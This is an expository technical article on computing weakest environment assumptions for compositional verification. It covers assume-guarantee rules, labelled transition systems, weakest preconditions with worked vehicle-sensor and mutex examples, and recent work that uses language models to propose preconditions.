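# Automatic generation of weakest environment assumptions for compositional verification

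## Components, environments and the weakest assumption

Compositional verification means proving that a large system meets a requirement by examining its parts one at a time. The part being examined is the component, and everything it interacts with, including other software, sensors and the physical world, is its environment. A component is often safe in some environments and unsafe in others, so a proof about the component alone needs a condition on the environment. The weakest environment assumption is the least restrictive sufficient condition, and it is met by exactly those environments in which the component is safe. Algorithms can compute or learn such assumptions. Weakest assumptions may also matter for AI systems, because a safety proof for an AI system holds only relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A weakest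 assumption might specify what that model has to get right.

Compositional verification splits a system into components because the whole system can be too large to check at once. Model checking explores every state that a finite model can reach and looks for one that breaks the requirement. Monolithic verification, which applies model checking to the whole system at once, runs into state explosion. Grumberg and Long explain in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994) that the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of parallel processes.

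Checking a component by itself avoids the state explosion, but it requires a model of the component's environment. The default is the most general environment, which may invoke any interface action in any order and may refuse any service the component needs. Almost no component passes a check against it. In *Open Systems in TLA*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) give the example of a combinational circuit. If an input line that should carry 0 or 1 receives a voltage level of 1/2, the output leaves its intended range, however good the design. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002) call the default "overly pessimistic" and describe a component that protects every access to a shared variable with a mutex, a lock that only one party can hold at a time. The most general environment can access the variable without taking the lock,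 so the model checker reports a violation even though the component's code is correct.

Developers then write an assumption by hand to rule out the false alarm. Some assumptions look easy once written down, such as "no file is closed before it is opened" and, for a spacecraft, "no docking manoeuvre before the launch abort system has gone", both from Păsăreanu's lecture slides *Automated Compositional Verification part 1* (2012). Finding one usually takes several attempts, because it has to be strong enough to remove the false alarms and still be true of the real environment. Early tools, such as the checker for multithreaded programs that Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer describe in *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs* (2002), relied on the programmer to supply the environment assumption. In *Learning to divide and conquer* (2008), Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues blame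 this kind of human input for the limited practical impact of such tools.

### A channel in two parts

Automatic generation requires a precise model of components. A labelled transition system (LTS) M has a finite set of states, including an initial state, a set αM of observable actions (its alphabet), and transitions between states. Each transition is labelled with either an action from αM or τ, an internal step that the environment cannot observe. A special state π, which has no outgoing transitions, marks a safety violation. An LTS is deterministic if it has no τ-transitions and no state from which the same action leads to two different states.

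Păsăreanu and colleagues use a small communication channel as their running example. Input takes in a piece of data and sends it to Output, which receives the data, emits it and acknowledges. A third automaton, Order, specifies that inputs and outputs must come in matched pairs, with the input first. All three automata start in state 0.

| Automaton | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
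| Input | input → 1 | send → 2 | ack → 0 |
| Output | send → 1 | output → 2 | ack → 0 |
| Order | input → 1 | output → 0 | (no such state) |
| Order, error version | input → 1, output → π | output → 0, input → π | (no such state) |

A trace is a finite sequence of observable actions that an LTS can perform from its initial state, so ⟨input, send⟩ is a trace of Input. Projecting a trace t onto an alphabet Σ, written t↾Σ, deletes every action outside Σ. For example, the trace ⟨input, send, output, ack⟩ becomes ⟨input, output⟩ when projected onto {input, output}. Projecting an LTS M onto Σ, written M↾Σ, relabels its transitions on actions outside Σ as τ, so the steps still happen but the environment cannot observe them or synchronise with them.

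Parallel composition, M₁‖M₂, runs two LTSs that perform shared actions together and all other actions independently. Input and Output share send and ack. Only four of their nine state pairs are reachable, and the composed channel can only repeat the sequence input, send, output, ack. Composition can block behaviour but never adds any, so every trace of M₁‖M₂, projected onto αM₁, is a trace of M₁.

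A safety property is a requirement that nothing bad happens, so every violation shows in a finite trace. Formally, it is a deterministic LTS P without π, whose traces are the acceptable behaviours. M satisfies P, written M ⊨ P, when every trace of M, projected onto αP, is a trace of P. To check this automatically, a tool builds the error automaton P_err from P by adding a transition to π wherever a state has no transition for an action in αP. The last row of the table shows the result for Order. M violates P exactly when π is reachable in M‖P_err, and any path to π is a counterexample.

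In Input‖Output‖Order_err the state π is unreachable, so the channel is correct. Without Output, π can be reached in one step. The action output is not in Input's alphabet, so Input cannot block it, and the most general environment can begin with ⟨output⟩. The environment can also produce two outputs for one input, or acknowledge data it never emitted, after which Input accepts a second item too early, as in ⟨input, send, ack, input⟩. Input itself is not faulty, but it needs a partner that behaves roughly as Output does, and the question is how closely that partner must match Output.

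### The triple and the two-premise rule

The assume-guarantee triple ⟨A⟩M⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. Formally, for every environment E, if E‖M ⊨ A then E‖M ⊨ P. Writing "true" in place of A means there is no assumption.

There are infinitely many possible environments, but Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that one search covers them all. When A and P are safety properties, the triple holds exactly when π is unreachable in A‖M‖P_err. If the search finds a trace to π, we can project that trace onto A's alphabet and build an environment that performs only the resulting sequence. This environment satisfies A but breaks P when composed with M, so the triple is false. Conversely, if the triple is false, some environment satisfies A but breaks P when composed with M. The violating trace, projected onto A's alphabet, is a trace of A, so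 A‖M‖P_err can follow the violating trace to π.

The basic rule for a system of two components has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ (M₁ meets P under the assumption A)
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ (M₂ satisfies A)

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M₁‖M₂ ⟨P⟩.

The rule is sound. M₂ satisfies A on its own, and composition adds no behaviour, so M₁‖M₂ also satisfies A. The triple ⟨A⟩M₁⟨P⟩ means that every system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P. M₁‖M₂ is such a system, so it satisfies P.

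Showing that M₂ satisfies A is called discharging the assumption. If the whole system satisfies P, a suitable A always exists, because M₂ itself can be used as A, but this saves no work. The rule saves work when A is much smaller than M₂ but still strong enough to ensure that M₁ satisfies P.

Because M₂ must satisfy A unconditionally, the two-premise rule is not circular. Circular arguments, in which each component behaves correctly on the assumption that the other does, need more care, and Abadi and Lamport show when they are valid. Suppose two variables, c and d, both start at 0, and one process keeps copying d into c while the other keeps copying c into d. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other does. It follows that both variables stay at 0 forever, because whichever process changed its variable first would break its guarantee before its assumption had failed. The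 same argument fails if "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1". Each process would eventually set its variable to 1 if the other did, but both variables stay at 0. Neither process can be identified as the first to break its guarantee, because a violation of "eventually 1" does not happen at any particular instant.

### The weakest assumption

More than one assumption can complete a proof. For Input and Order, an engineer might write an assumption that requires send, output and ack to repeat in strict rotation. This assumption is sufficient, meaning that it is strong enough for Input to meet Order, and Output satisfies it. But Păsăreanu and colleagues also consider a variant of Output that can accept several sends before it emits anything. The variant can perform ⟨send, send⟩, so it violates the assumption. The channel is still correct with this variant, because Input never sends twice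 without an ack in between. The check fails only because the assumption is stricter than necessary.

The weakest assumption A_w removes this ambiguity. For a component M, a property P and an interface alphabet Σ (the actions through which an assumption may constrain the environment), it is a deterministic LTS with alphabet Σ such that, for every environment E,

E ⊨ A_w if and only if M‖(E↾Σ) ⊨ P.

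The left-to-right direction of the equivalence makes the assumption safe, because the component meets its property in any environment E that satisfies A_w. Any sufficient assumption is safe in this sense, including the useless one that forbids every action. The right-to-left direction also makes A_w permissive, since every environment in which the component meets its property satisfies A_w. The strict rotation lacked this second property. Permissiveness also makes a negative result informative. When an environment fails the weakest assumption over the complete interface, the composed system violates P, so no other assumption could have made the proof succeed.

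For Input, Order and the alphabet {send, output, ack}, the weakest assumption has four states. Three of them encode the rotation, with no output before a send and exactly one output between a send and its ack. The fourth allows everything. The environment enters it by attempting a step that Input would never take part in, such as an ack before any send or a second send before the ack. Since Input has to join in both of those actions, composition blocks the attempt, and nothing the environment might have done afterwards can violate Order. A person writing the assumption by hand would probably not think to permit this, but the variant of Output needs it.

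Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove by construction that an LTS with this property exists whenever some environment can keep the component safe. The error traces of its error automaton are exactly the error traces of M‖P_err, projected onto the interface. Both halves of the equivalence then follow by contradiction. If E satisfied the assumption but the system violated P, E could perform the violating trace's projection onto the interface, which is an error trace of the assumption, so E would not satisfy the assumption after all. If E failed the assumption but the system satisfied P, E would have a trace that agrees on the interface with some error trace of M‖P_err, and interleaving the two would give a system trace that violates P.

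A weakest assumption depends on the component, the property and the interface alphabet. If the channel only had to alternate send and ack, Input would guarantee this by itself, and the weakest assumption would permit everything. If a component can reach an error by internal steps alone, no environment can prevent the violation, and the algorithm reports that the property is false. When the actual environment M₂ is known, the complete interface is (αM₁ ∪ αP) ∩ αM₂. In the channel example, this excludes input, which Output never performs, and includes output, which is in Order's alphabet although Input never performs it. A smaller alphabet gives a different and possibly stronger assumption.

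"Safe" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. An environment that never accepts a send satisfies the weakest assumption for Input, because one item comes in, nothing else happens, and Order holds. Giannakopoulou and colleagues point out that a component combined with its weakest assumption may deadlock, or that the assumption may require the environment to hold some lock forever. They treat such results as a sign that something is wrong with the component, which seems right, but detecting the problem requires a person or a further check.

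### Origins

Reasoning under explicit assumptions is about two decades older than the algorithms that generate them. Around 1980, the usual way to verify parallel programs was to prove the finished parts correct separately and then prove that the proofs did not interfere. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), objected that this method exposes a mistaken assumption only after other work depends on it. He proposed that each specification include a rely-condition, which states what interference the developer may assume, and a guarantee-condition, which states what interference the program may cause. The triple comes from Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984), and Grumberg and Long describe the two-premise argument as the typical proof in that style. Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy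 with the first theorem that they knew of that could handle circular assumptions, for safety properties. Meanwhile, researchers in other fields had worked on the problem of finding the assumption. In work on communication protocols, Merlin and Bochmann posed it as submodule construction, in which the missing part of a module is constructed from the specifications of the whole module and of the other part. In control theory, the problem appeared as supervisory control. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), reduced the existence of a supervisor to finding the largest controllable language inside a given legal language, where "largest" corresponds to "weakest" here. Giannakopoulou and colleagues list both approaches as related to their own method and knew of no earlier work that had applied them directly to model checking.

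## Weakest preconditions: deriving an assumption from program code

When the component is sequential code, the simplest environment assumption is a precondition, a condition on the values of the variables when the code starts. The environment is whatever sets those values, such as a calling program, a user or a sensor. A postcondition says what must hold when the code ends. The weakest precondition of code S for a postcondition Q, written wp(S, Q), holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to end in a state that satisfies Q. King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025), in *FuzzFeed*, credit Edsger Dijkstra's 1975 calculus as the first manual method for deriving the weakest precondition from the code. The calculus works backwards from Q, one statement at a time.

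### The rules

| Statement | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := E | Q with E in place of x |
| S₁; S₂ | wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q)) |
| if b then S₁ else S₂ | (b ⇒ wp(S₁, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(S₂, Q)) |
| assert b | b ∧ Q |
| assume b | b ⇒ Q |
| havoc x | Q for every value of x |

The assignment rule substitutes backwards. For x := x + 1 and the postcondition x ≥ 5, replacing x with x + 1 gives x + 1 ≥ 5, so x must be at least 4 beforehand. An assertion causes an error if its condition is false, so the precondition must include that condition. *Verification Condition Generation* (Gurfinkel, 2018) includes the last two statements, which verification tools use internally. "Assume b" makes the tool disregard executions in which b is false, and "havoc x" gives x an arbitrary value. Both are useful for handling loops.

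The weakest precondition (wp) requires the code to terminate, while the weakest liberal precondition, wlp(S, Q), holds in every state from which S, without failing an assertion, either runs forever or ends in a state that satisfies Q. The two coincide for code without loops or recursion. For a loop that does nothing forever, wlp is true and wp is false. Many authors write "weakest precondition" for the liberal version, including Gurfinkel, whose definition only requires that every state in which the code can end satisfies Q. The liberal version is closer to the weakest assumption for a safety property, which an environment can also satisfy by letting nothing happen.

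### A vehicle and its sensor

A vehicle is approaching an obstacle. The true gap is an integer g, and the sensor's estimate of it is an integer e. In one control step, the vehicle stops if e ≤ 9. Otherwise it moves on at speed 4, and g becomes g − 4. After the step, g ≥ 1 must hold.

1. Stopping leaves g unchanged, so this branch needs g ≥ 1.
2. For the moving branch, putting g − 4 in place of g turns g ≥ 1 into g − 4 ≥ 1, which is g ≥ 5.
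3. The rule for conditionals combines the two: if e ≤ 9 then g ≥ 1, and if e ≥ 10 then g ≥ 5.

Since g ≥ 5 implies g ≥ 1, the result simplifies to: **g ≥ 1, and if e ≥ 10 then g ≥ 5.**

The first half requires that the gap not already be 0, since no estimate can restore it. The second half is a requirement on the sensor. If the gap is 5 or more, both branches are safe whatever the estimate. If the gap is between 1 and 4, the estimate must not exceed 9. All other errors in the estimate are harmless.

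An engineer writing this assumption by hand would probably require the sensor's estimate to be within some distance of the true gap, say 5. Together with g ≥ 1, this is sufficient, and 5 is the largest uniform bound that works, because an estimate of 10 at a gap of 4 is off by 6 and causes a collision. But the bound also excludes a sensor that reports 100 at a gap of 50, which cannot cause a collision in this step, and one that reports 9 at a gap of 1, which still makes the vehicle stop. The weakest precondition allows both. Since the postcondition requires only safety, the weakest precondition also allows a sensor that always reports 0, even though the vehicle would then never move.

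### Why loops stop the calculation

Now suppose that the vehicle measures the gap only once. It keeps moving, and subtracts 4 from its estimate at each step, until the estimate is 9 or less:

while e ≥ 10 do (g := g − 4; e := e − 4)

Working backwards through a loop is harder because the number of times its body runs depends on the starting state. Dijkstra's definition therefore covers every number of passes. For a loop "while b do S" with postcondition Q, let H₀ be ¬b ∧ Q, and let Hₖ₊₁ be H₀ ∨ (b ∧ wp(S, Hₖ)). If the body is deterministic, Hₖ describes the states from which the loop ends with Q true after at most k passes, and the loop's wp is the infinite disjunction H₀ ∨ H₁ ∨ H₂ ∨ …. The liberal version, wlp, is the infinite conjunction L₀ ∧ L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ …, where L₀ is true and Lₖ₊₁ is (¬b ⇒ Q) ∧ (b ⇒ wlp(S, Lₖ)).

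For the vehicle, L₁ requires g ≥ 1 if e ≤ 9. L₂ adds g ≥ 5 if e is between 10 and 13, L₃ adds g ≥ 9 if e is between 14 and 17, and so on indefinitely. A person can spot the pattern and write a formula that rounds the number of steps up to a whole number, but no algorithm can do this for every loop because the problem is undecidable in general.

The usual way out is a loop invariant, a condition I that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists the three things that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* says the Dafny verifier must prove about it:

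- I holds when execution first reaches the loop.
- If I and b hold, then I holds again after one pass through the body.
- If I holds and b does not, then Q holds.

These conditions contain no loop, so the ordinary rules can handle them. Gurfinkel's encoding replaces the loop with an assertion of the invariant I, a havoc of every variable that the body changes, and an assumption of I. The tool then checks one pass through the body from this arbitrary state and, separately, the code after the loop. The havoc discards all earlier information about the changed variables except what I records. Gurfinkel's example multiplies n by m through repeated addition, with a counter x and a running total p, and its invariant is p = x·m ∧ x ≤ n. Without x ≤ n, the tool could establish only that x ≥ n when the loop ends, and could not conclude that x = n and p = n·m.

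For the vehicle, one invariant that passes all three checks is e ≥ 6 ∧ g ≥ e − 5, which then serves as the loop's precondition. It is sufficient but not the weakest. With e = 13 and g = 5, the vehicle takes one step and ends safely at a gap of 1, but the invariant requires a gap of at least 8. Allowing "or" in the invariant recovers some of the safe cases it excludes, such as e = 9 with g = 1. It can't recover all of them, because the exact condition is a staircase with infinitely many steps, which no finite combination of linear inequalities in e and g describes.

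This is normal. Any invariant that passes the second and third checks implies the weakest liberal precondition, which is the weakest such invariant. A tool looks for an invariant in a language that its solver can handle, and if that language cannot express the weakest one, the resulting assumption demands more of the environment than necessary. *Program Analysis as Constraint Solving* (Gulwani, Srivastava and Venkatesan, 2008) makes this restriction explicit with a template, such as two linear inequalities joined by "or" with unknown coefficients. The tool converts the conditions on the invariant into a formula, and a solver searches for the coefficients. Every solution gives a valid proof, but if no suitable invariant fits the template, the tool finds nothing even when the program is correct.

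The choice between wp and wlp also matters when the code contains loops. If a programmer forgets the statement e := e − 4, the loop never ends when e ≥ 10, and the vehicle drives through the obstacle. The weakest liberal precondition still accepts these states, because the code never reaches the point where g ≥ 1 has to hold. A postcondition is not enough for a requirement that must hold throughout an execution, so the loop body also needs "assert g ≥ 1". With this assertion, the precondition rejects every state with e ≥ 10.

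### Sufficient and necessary preconditions

A sufficient precondition that is too strong rejects calls that would not have caused an error. *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in cccheck, a static checker for Microsoft's .NET code. An early version inferred sufficient preconditions, and professional programmers reported them as bugs. In one of the paper's examples, a method sums an array of 32-bit integers and asserts that the result is not negative. The sum may overflow, so even an array of three negative numbers can pass. Checking the exact precondition amounts to running the method. A tool might instead require every element to be non-negative and small, but this excludes many arrays that work.

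Cousot and colleagues therefore infer necessary preconditions, whose violation guarantees that the code will fail if it terminates. Their simplest analysis moves an assertion to the start of a method when every path reaches the assertion and its condition has the same value in both places.

Setting non-terminating runs aside, the weakest sufficient precondition holds in states from which no run fails, and the strongest necessary precondition holds in states from which at least one run succeeds. The two differ only for states from which some runs fail and others succeed, which requires non-determinism. Cousot and colleagues give the example of a loop that steps through an array and goes one position too far unless a non-deterministic function ends it earlier. The weakest sufficient precondition is false, because the loop can fail on any array. The strongest necessary precondition is that the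 array isn't empty, because the loop always fails on an empty array.

On large industrial code without annotations, their analyses found necessary preconditions for almost 64% of the methods that had warnings. In 27% of these cases the preconditions were also sufficient, so all warnings in the method disappeared. For annotated code the figures were over 68% and almost 50%. Necessary preconditions suit a tool that reports bugs to programmers, because it never flags a caller that might be correct, but they are not enough to guarantee safety, since a caller can meet one and still cause a failure. Seghir and Kroening (2013), in *Counterexample guided precondition interface*, aim for preconditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so that each violation is a real error, but such preconditions cannot in general be computed for programs with loops.

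### Unknown procedures

In the array example, the precondition puts the whole burden on the array, although the trouble lies in what the non-deterministic function returns. If that function is a library call or a sensor, it makes more sense to place a condition on the function. Albarghouthi, Dillig and Gurfinkel (2016), in *Maximal Specification Synthesis*, do this for programs that call procedures whose code is unavailable. They look for the most permissive specifications under which the caller is correct, where a specification is a relation between a procedure's arguments and its return values. Their algorithm works as follows:

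1. Give every unknown procedure the specification "true", which lets it return anything.
2. Run a verifier on the caller. If the caller is safe, stop.
3. Otherwise, collect the failing paths found so far and compute the weakest specifications that make all of them safe.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new specifications.

Step 3 uses abduction, which finds a missing premise. Given known facts χ and a desired conclusion C, the weakest condition on certain variables that makes C follow is "for all values of the other variables, χ implies C". Quantifier elimination then removes the "for all".

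Their introductory example has an unknown procedure lock that takes and returns a value of 0 or 1. The caller starts with 0, may call lock repeatedly on the latest value, and asserts after each call that the result is 1. With the specification "true", the first call can return 0, so the algorithm requires lock to return 1 when its argument is 0. The verifier then finds a path with two calls, where the second call receives 1 and can still return 0. The next specification requires lock to return 1 for either argument, and the verifier accepts the program.

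The same scheme applies to the vehicle's sensor. If sense is an unknown procedure that takes g and returns e, and we know that g ≥ 1, abduction yields the earlier requirement that sense return at most 9 when the gap is between 1 and 4.

A single unknown that the program calls once has a unique weakest specification, but several unknowns may not. Suppose the distance the vehicle travels is also unknown because it depends on a motor controller. The designer could limit that distance to 4, in which case the sensor may report 10 or more at any gap of at least 5. Or the designer could allow a distance of up to 9, in which case the sensor may report 10 or more only at gaps of at least 10. In both cases, relaxing one specification requires tightening the other, so neither pair is weaker than the other. The sensor and motor together still have a unique weakest condition, which is that the distance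 travelled after a reading of 10 or more stays below the gap. The ambiguity appears only when each supplier needs a separate specification. The algorithm weakens one specification at a time while holding the others fixed, so its answer depends on where it starts and is only one possible division of responsibility.

Calling the same unknown procedure twice causes a different problem, because both calls must obey one specification. Albarghouthi and colleagues give the example of requiring that no two returned real numbers x and y satisfy y = x + 1. One maximal specification allows the numbers in infinitely many intervals, (0, 1], (2, 3] and so on, which no finite formula in linear real arithmetic can express. The algorithm may therefore run forever, although it terminates for programs whose variables have finitely many values.

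Albarghouthi and colleagues tested the method on six simplified Windows device drivers from a verification competition. They deleted the hand-written stand-ins for four kernel routines and for the initialisation code, then had the tool infer specifications from how the drivers used them. Initialisation took between 1 and 184 seconds per driver, and each kernel routine took under three minutes. On inspection, every specification for a kernel routine was either equivalent to the hand-written version or more permissive. Nobody checked the results against the real kernel. That check is still needed, because such specifications state only what the driver needs.

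An unknown procedure with the specification "false" can never return, so its caller is vacuously safe. Albarghouthi and colleagues exclude this specification. In *Specification Synthesis with Constrained Horn Clauses*, Prabhu, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2021) likewise look for maximal specifications under which execution can still reach the assertions.

### Preconditions from language models

When symbolic methods fail on a program, a language model can propose a precondition, but someone then has to check that it is sufficient and that it is the weakest.

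King and colleagues check both directions with fuzz testing, which runs a program on many pseudo-random inputs. Their system, FuzzFeed, prompts a model to write the precondition as a Java method. One round of fuzzing looks for inputs that the method accepts but on which the program fails. Once it finds none, a second round looks for inputs that the method rejects but on which the program succeeds. FuzzFeed sends any such input back to the model and requests a repair. King and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, on 70 small array programs, five times each, and compared the answers by hand with known weakest preconditions. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

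| Type of program | Programs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with fuzzing | o4-mini | o4-mini with fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition says "some element…" | 20 | 55% | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Precondition says "every element…" | 36 | 73% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Sorting | 8 | 35% | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Binary search | 6 | 70% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

The perfect score comes from the comparison by hand. Fuzzing alone shows only that a precondition is likely sufficient and likely weakest. It revealed that o4-mini had overlooked integer overflow, but it generally failed on three programs that swap values. Their preconditions were so specific that the fuzzer could not produce any input satisfying them, so wrong answers passed.

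For deterministic code that always terminates, a precondition P is weakest exactly when every run from P succeeds and every run from ¬P fails. A verifier could check each half as an ordinary verification task with its own loop invariants. King and colleagues leave formal checking to future work, and *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) reports that many of its conditions are beyond automated provers. That benchmark accepts a proposed precondition if it agrees with a reference answer on every test input. This checks both halves, but only on the tested inputs, and it requires someone to know the correct answer already.

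*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) checks sufficiency more strictly and weakness less directly. GPT-5, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5 wrote preconditions and postconditions for 164 Python problems from English descriptions, without seeing the code. A symbolic execution tool then searched for up to 60 seconds for an input that the proposed precondition accepts but the reference precondition rejects, or on which a correct program violates the postcondition. Depending on the model, 66.7% to 81.1% of single attempts passed, and 10.4% to 12.4% failed because their preconditions accepted invalid inputs. A precondition that rejects every input would also pass, so the paper tests weakness indirectly, by checking whether the specification exposes the bugs in deliberately faulty programs. A specification cannot expose a bug if its precondition excludes the inputs that trigger it. GPT-5 did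 best on this measure, but at most 29.9% of its specifications were sound and exposed every faulty program. A vague postcondition can cause a miss as easily as a narrow precondition.

Language models can also propose specifications for library calls. Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts*, prove the calling program correct under the proposed specifications and fuzz the library to test whether it satisfies them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro proposing specifications, their tool solved 38 of 43 C++ benchmarks, against 19 with a decision-tree learner. It solved 41 with Gemini when the specifications only had to hold for the calling program's use of the library. Manual inspection found that all the resulting specifications were true of the libraries, but the procedure does not check that they are as permissive as possible.

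The relaxed version can verify faulty programs. Uppar and colleagues built 30 programs with bugs on execution paths too rare for the fuzzer to find. The tool rejected all 30 when specifications had to hold for every use of the library, but wrongly verified 11 when they only had to hold in context. They call the faulty programs unrealistic, but one would expect a safety-critical failure to occur on a rare path. Testing an assumption in common situations is weak evidence that it holds in rare ones.

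*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model even for the checking. The system prompts the model to reason through a C or C++ function, report remaining memory errors and reduce the preconditions to those that callers must still satisfy. This may find bugs, but it does not prove that the remaining preconditions are sufficient.

### Behaviour over time

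However well it is inferred, a precondition constrains only the starting state, so it can't forbid outside changes to the variables while the code runs. The rules assume that once the code has started, only the code changes its variables. The calculation no longer applies if the obstacle is a car that reverses during the vehicle's control step, or if another thread overwrites a variable in shared memory between two statements.

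A precondition also does not directly specify the order in which the environment may act. Suppose the vehicle moves only when its current estimate e and its previous estimate p are both at least 10. The weakest precondition of one step requires both g ≥ 1 and, if e and p are both at least 10, g ≥ 5. This is correct, but p is part of the vehicle's own memory. The sensor's designer needs a rule about sequences of readings, namely that while the gap is between 1 and 4, a reading of 10 or more must not directly follow another. Extra variables can record such history, but somebody has to decide in advance which history matters. An assumption written as an automaton keeps that history in its states, and an algorithm can work out which states it needs.

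## Computing the weakest assumption from a finite-state model

When the component is available as a labelled transition system (LTS), an algorithm can compute its weakest assumption directly. Giannakopoulou and colleagues published the algorithm in 2002 and built it into LTSA, an LTS model checker. The algorithm takes a component M, a property P and an interface alphabet Σ. It finds every sequence of interface actions that might end in a violation of P, forbids those sequences and allows all others.

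### The construction

1. Compose M with the error automaton P_err.
2. Relabel every action outside Σ as τ and minimise the result by merging equivalent states. If π is unreachable, stop: M is safe in every environment.
3. Propagate the error backwards, turning every state from which τ-steps alone can reach π into π. If this happens to the initial state, stop: M is unsafe in every environment. Otherwise, delete all states that cannot reach π.
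4. Determinise the result with the subset construction, in which each new state is the set of all states that the LTS could be in after a given trace. If a set contains π, treat the whole set as π.
5. Complete the automaton by adding a sink state θ, which has a transition back to itself for every action in Σ. Wherever another state (except π) has no transition for an action in Σ, add one to θ.
6. Delete π and all transitions into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

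Step 3 is needed because the environment can refuse an interface action but cannot stop a τ-step, so once τ-steps alone lead to π, it cannot prevent the violation. Similarly, the environment cannot control the component's internal choices, so step 4 makes the assumption forbid any trace that can lead to a violation, even if only some of those choices lead to one. Step 5 makes the assumption permissive, because a missing transition cannot contribute to a violation and so need not be forbidden.

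### A mutex and a writer

In the 2002 paper's example, the component consists of Writer, which updates a shared variable inside a critical section, and Mutex, the lock meant to protect it. Actions starting with W belong to Writer, and those starting with E belong to the environment. The property, called Exclusion here, requires that Writer and the environment never be in their critical sections at the same time.

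| Automaton | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutex | E.acquire → 1, W.acquire → 2 | E.release → 0 | W.release → 0 |
| Writer | W.acquire → 1 | W.enterCS → 2, W.release → 0 | W.exitCS → 1 |
| Exclusion | E.enterCS → 1, W.enterCS → 2 | E.exitCS → 0 | W.exitCS → 0 |

In each state, the error version of Exclusion sends every missing action to the error state π, so leaving the critical section without having entered it also counts as a violation. The interface alphabet contains the four E actions: E.acquire and E.release, which Mutex shares with the environment, and E.enterCS and E.exitCS, which come from the property.

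Composing the three automata gives seven reachable states and π. Hiding the W actions then makes several states equivalent. For example, if the environment has neither the lock nor access to the critical section, Writer may be idle, holding the lock or inside the critical section, and it can move among these three situations by τ-steps alone. Minimisation merges them. Four states and π remain, and each of the four describes the environment's own position:

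| State | Environment's position | E.acquire | E.release | E.enterCS | E.exitCS | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | neither lock nor critical section | L | none | C or π | π | none |
| L | lock only | none | N | B | π | none |
| C | critical section only | B | none | π | N | π |
| B | both | none | C | π | L | none |

From N, the action E.enterCS leads to π if Writer is already inside the critical section, and to C otherwise. But C is not safe either, because Writer can still take the lock and enter, which is the τ-step from C to π.

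Backward propagation therefore turns C into π. E.enterCS from N now always leads to π, and so does E.release from B, because releasing the lock while still inside the critical section would lead to C. N, L and B remain. The automaton is already deterministic, so step 4 changes nothing. If C had remained until then, step 4 would have turned the set {C, π} into π anyway.

Completion adds three transitions to θ from the other states, and deleting π leaves the assumption:

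| State | E.acquire | E.release | E.enterCS | E.exitCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | L | θ | forbidden | forbidden |
| L | θ | N | B | forbidden |
| B | θ | forbidden | forbidden | L |
| θ | θ | θ | θ | θ |

In words, the environment may enter the critical section only while holding the lock, must leave before releasing it, and must alternate entries and exits. The transitions to θ cover attempts that Mutex never accepts, such as releasing a free lock or acquiring the same lock twice.

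An engineer writing the assumption by hand might allow only the usual cycle of acquire, enter, exit and release. The generated assumption also allows an environment to enter several times before releasing the lock, or to take the lock and never enter. Such differences can be useful for comparing alternative designs. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) proposes comparing them by robustness, which it defines as the largest set of deviations from a normal environment under which a system's property still holds.

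### Three verdicts

Ordinary model checking of an isolated component returns "true" if the property holds in every environment and "false" if at least one environment leads to a violation. In the second case, the algorithm reports "false" only if a violation is possible in every environment. Otherwise, it returns the assumption that separates the environments in which the property holds from those in which it can be violated.

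Small changes to the example produce the other two verdicts. If the property only requires W.enterCS and W.exitCS to alternate, Writer guarantees this by itself, so π is unreachable after step 2 and the answer is "true". If the component instead contains two writers, one of which ignores the lock, and the property forbids them to be in the critical section at the same time, they can violate it without any action by the environment. Step 3 then turns the initial state into π, and the answer is "false". Some runs may still satisfy the property, but no environment can rule out all the runs that violate it.

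The algorithm does not always return "false" for a faulty component. If the component has a single writer that ignores the lock, the algorithm returns the assumption that the environment never enters the critical section, because the original property still holds in that case. This result is correct, but someone has to read the assumption to notice that the fault is in the component.

### Why the result is the weakest

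Let B be the set of all error traces of M‖P_err, projected onto Σ. The proof depends on the claim that the assumption forbids a trace exactly when the trace has a prefix in B.

The claim follows from checking each step. Hiding performs the projection, and minimisation must preserve error traces. If τ-steps lead from a state s to π, then every visible trace that can reach s is already in B, so turning s into π creates no new error traces. It also removes the traces that continue past s, but each of those begins with a member of B. Deleting states that cannot reach π removes no error trace. After determinisation, a trace leads to π exactly when at least one of its possible paths did before. Completion adds only harmless traces, and the final deletion forbids the traces that lead to π.

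Giannakopoulou and colleagues state the claim as an equality between B and the error traces of the assumption's error automaton. Read literally, the equality fails in their own example, because ⟨E.enterCS, E.enterCS⟩ is an error trace of M‖P_err, but the assumption's error automaton reaches π after the first action and stops there. The theorem still holds, since any environment that can perform the longer trace can also perform the shorter one.

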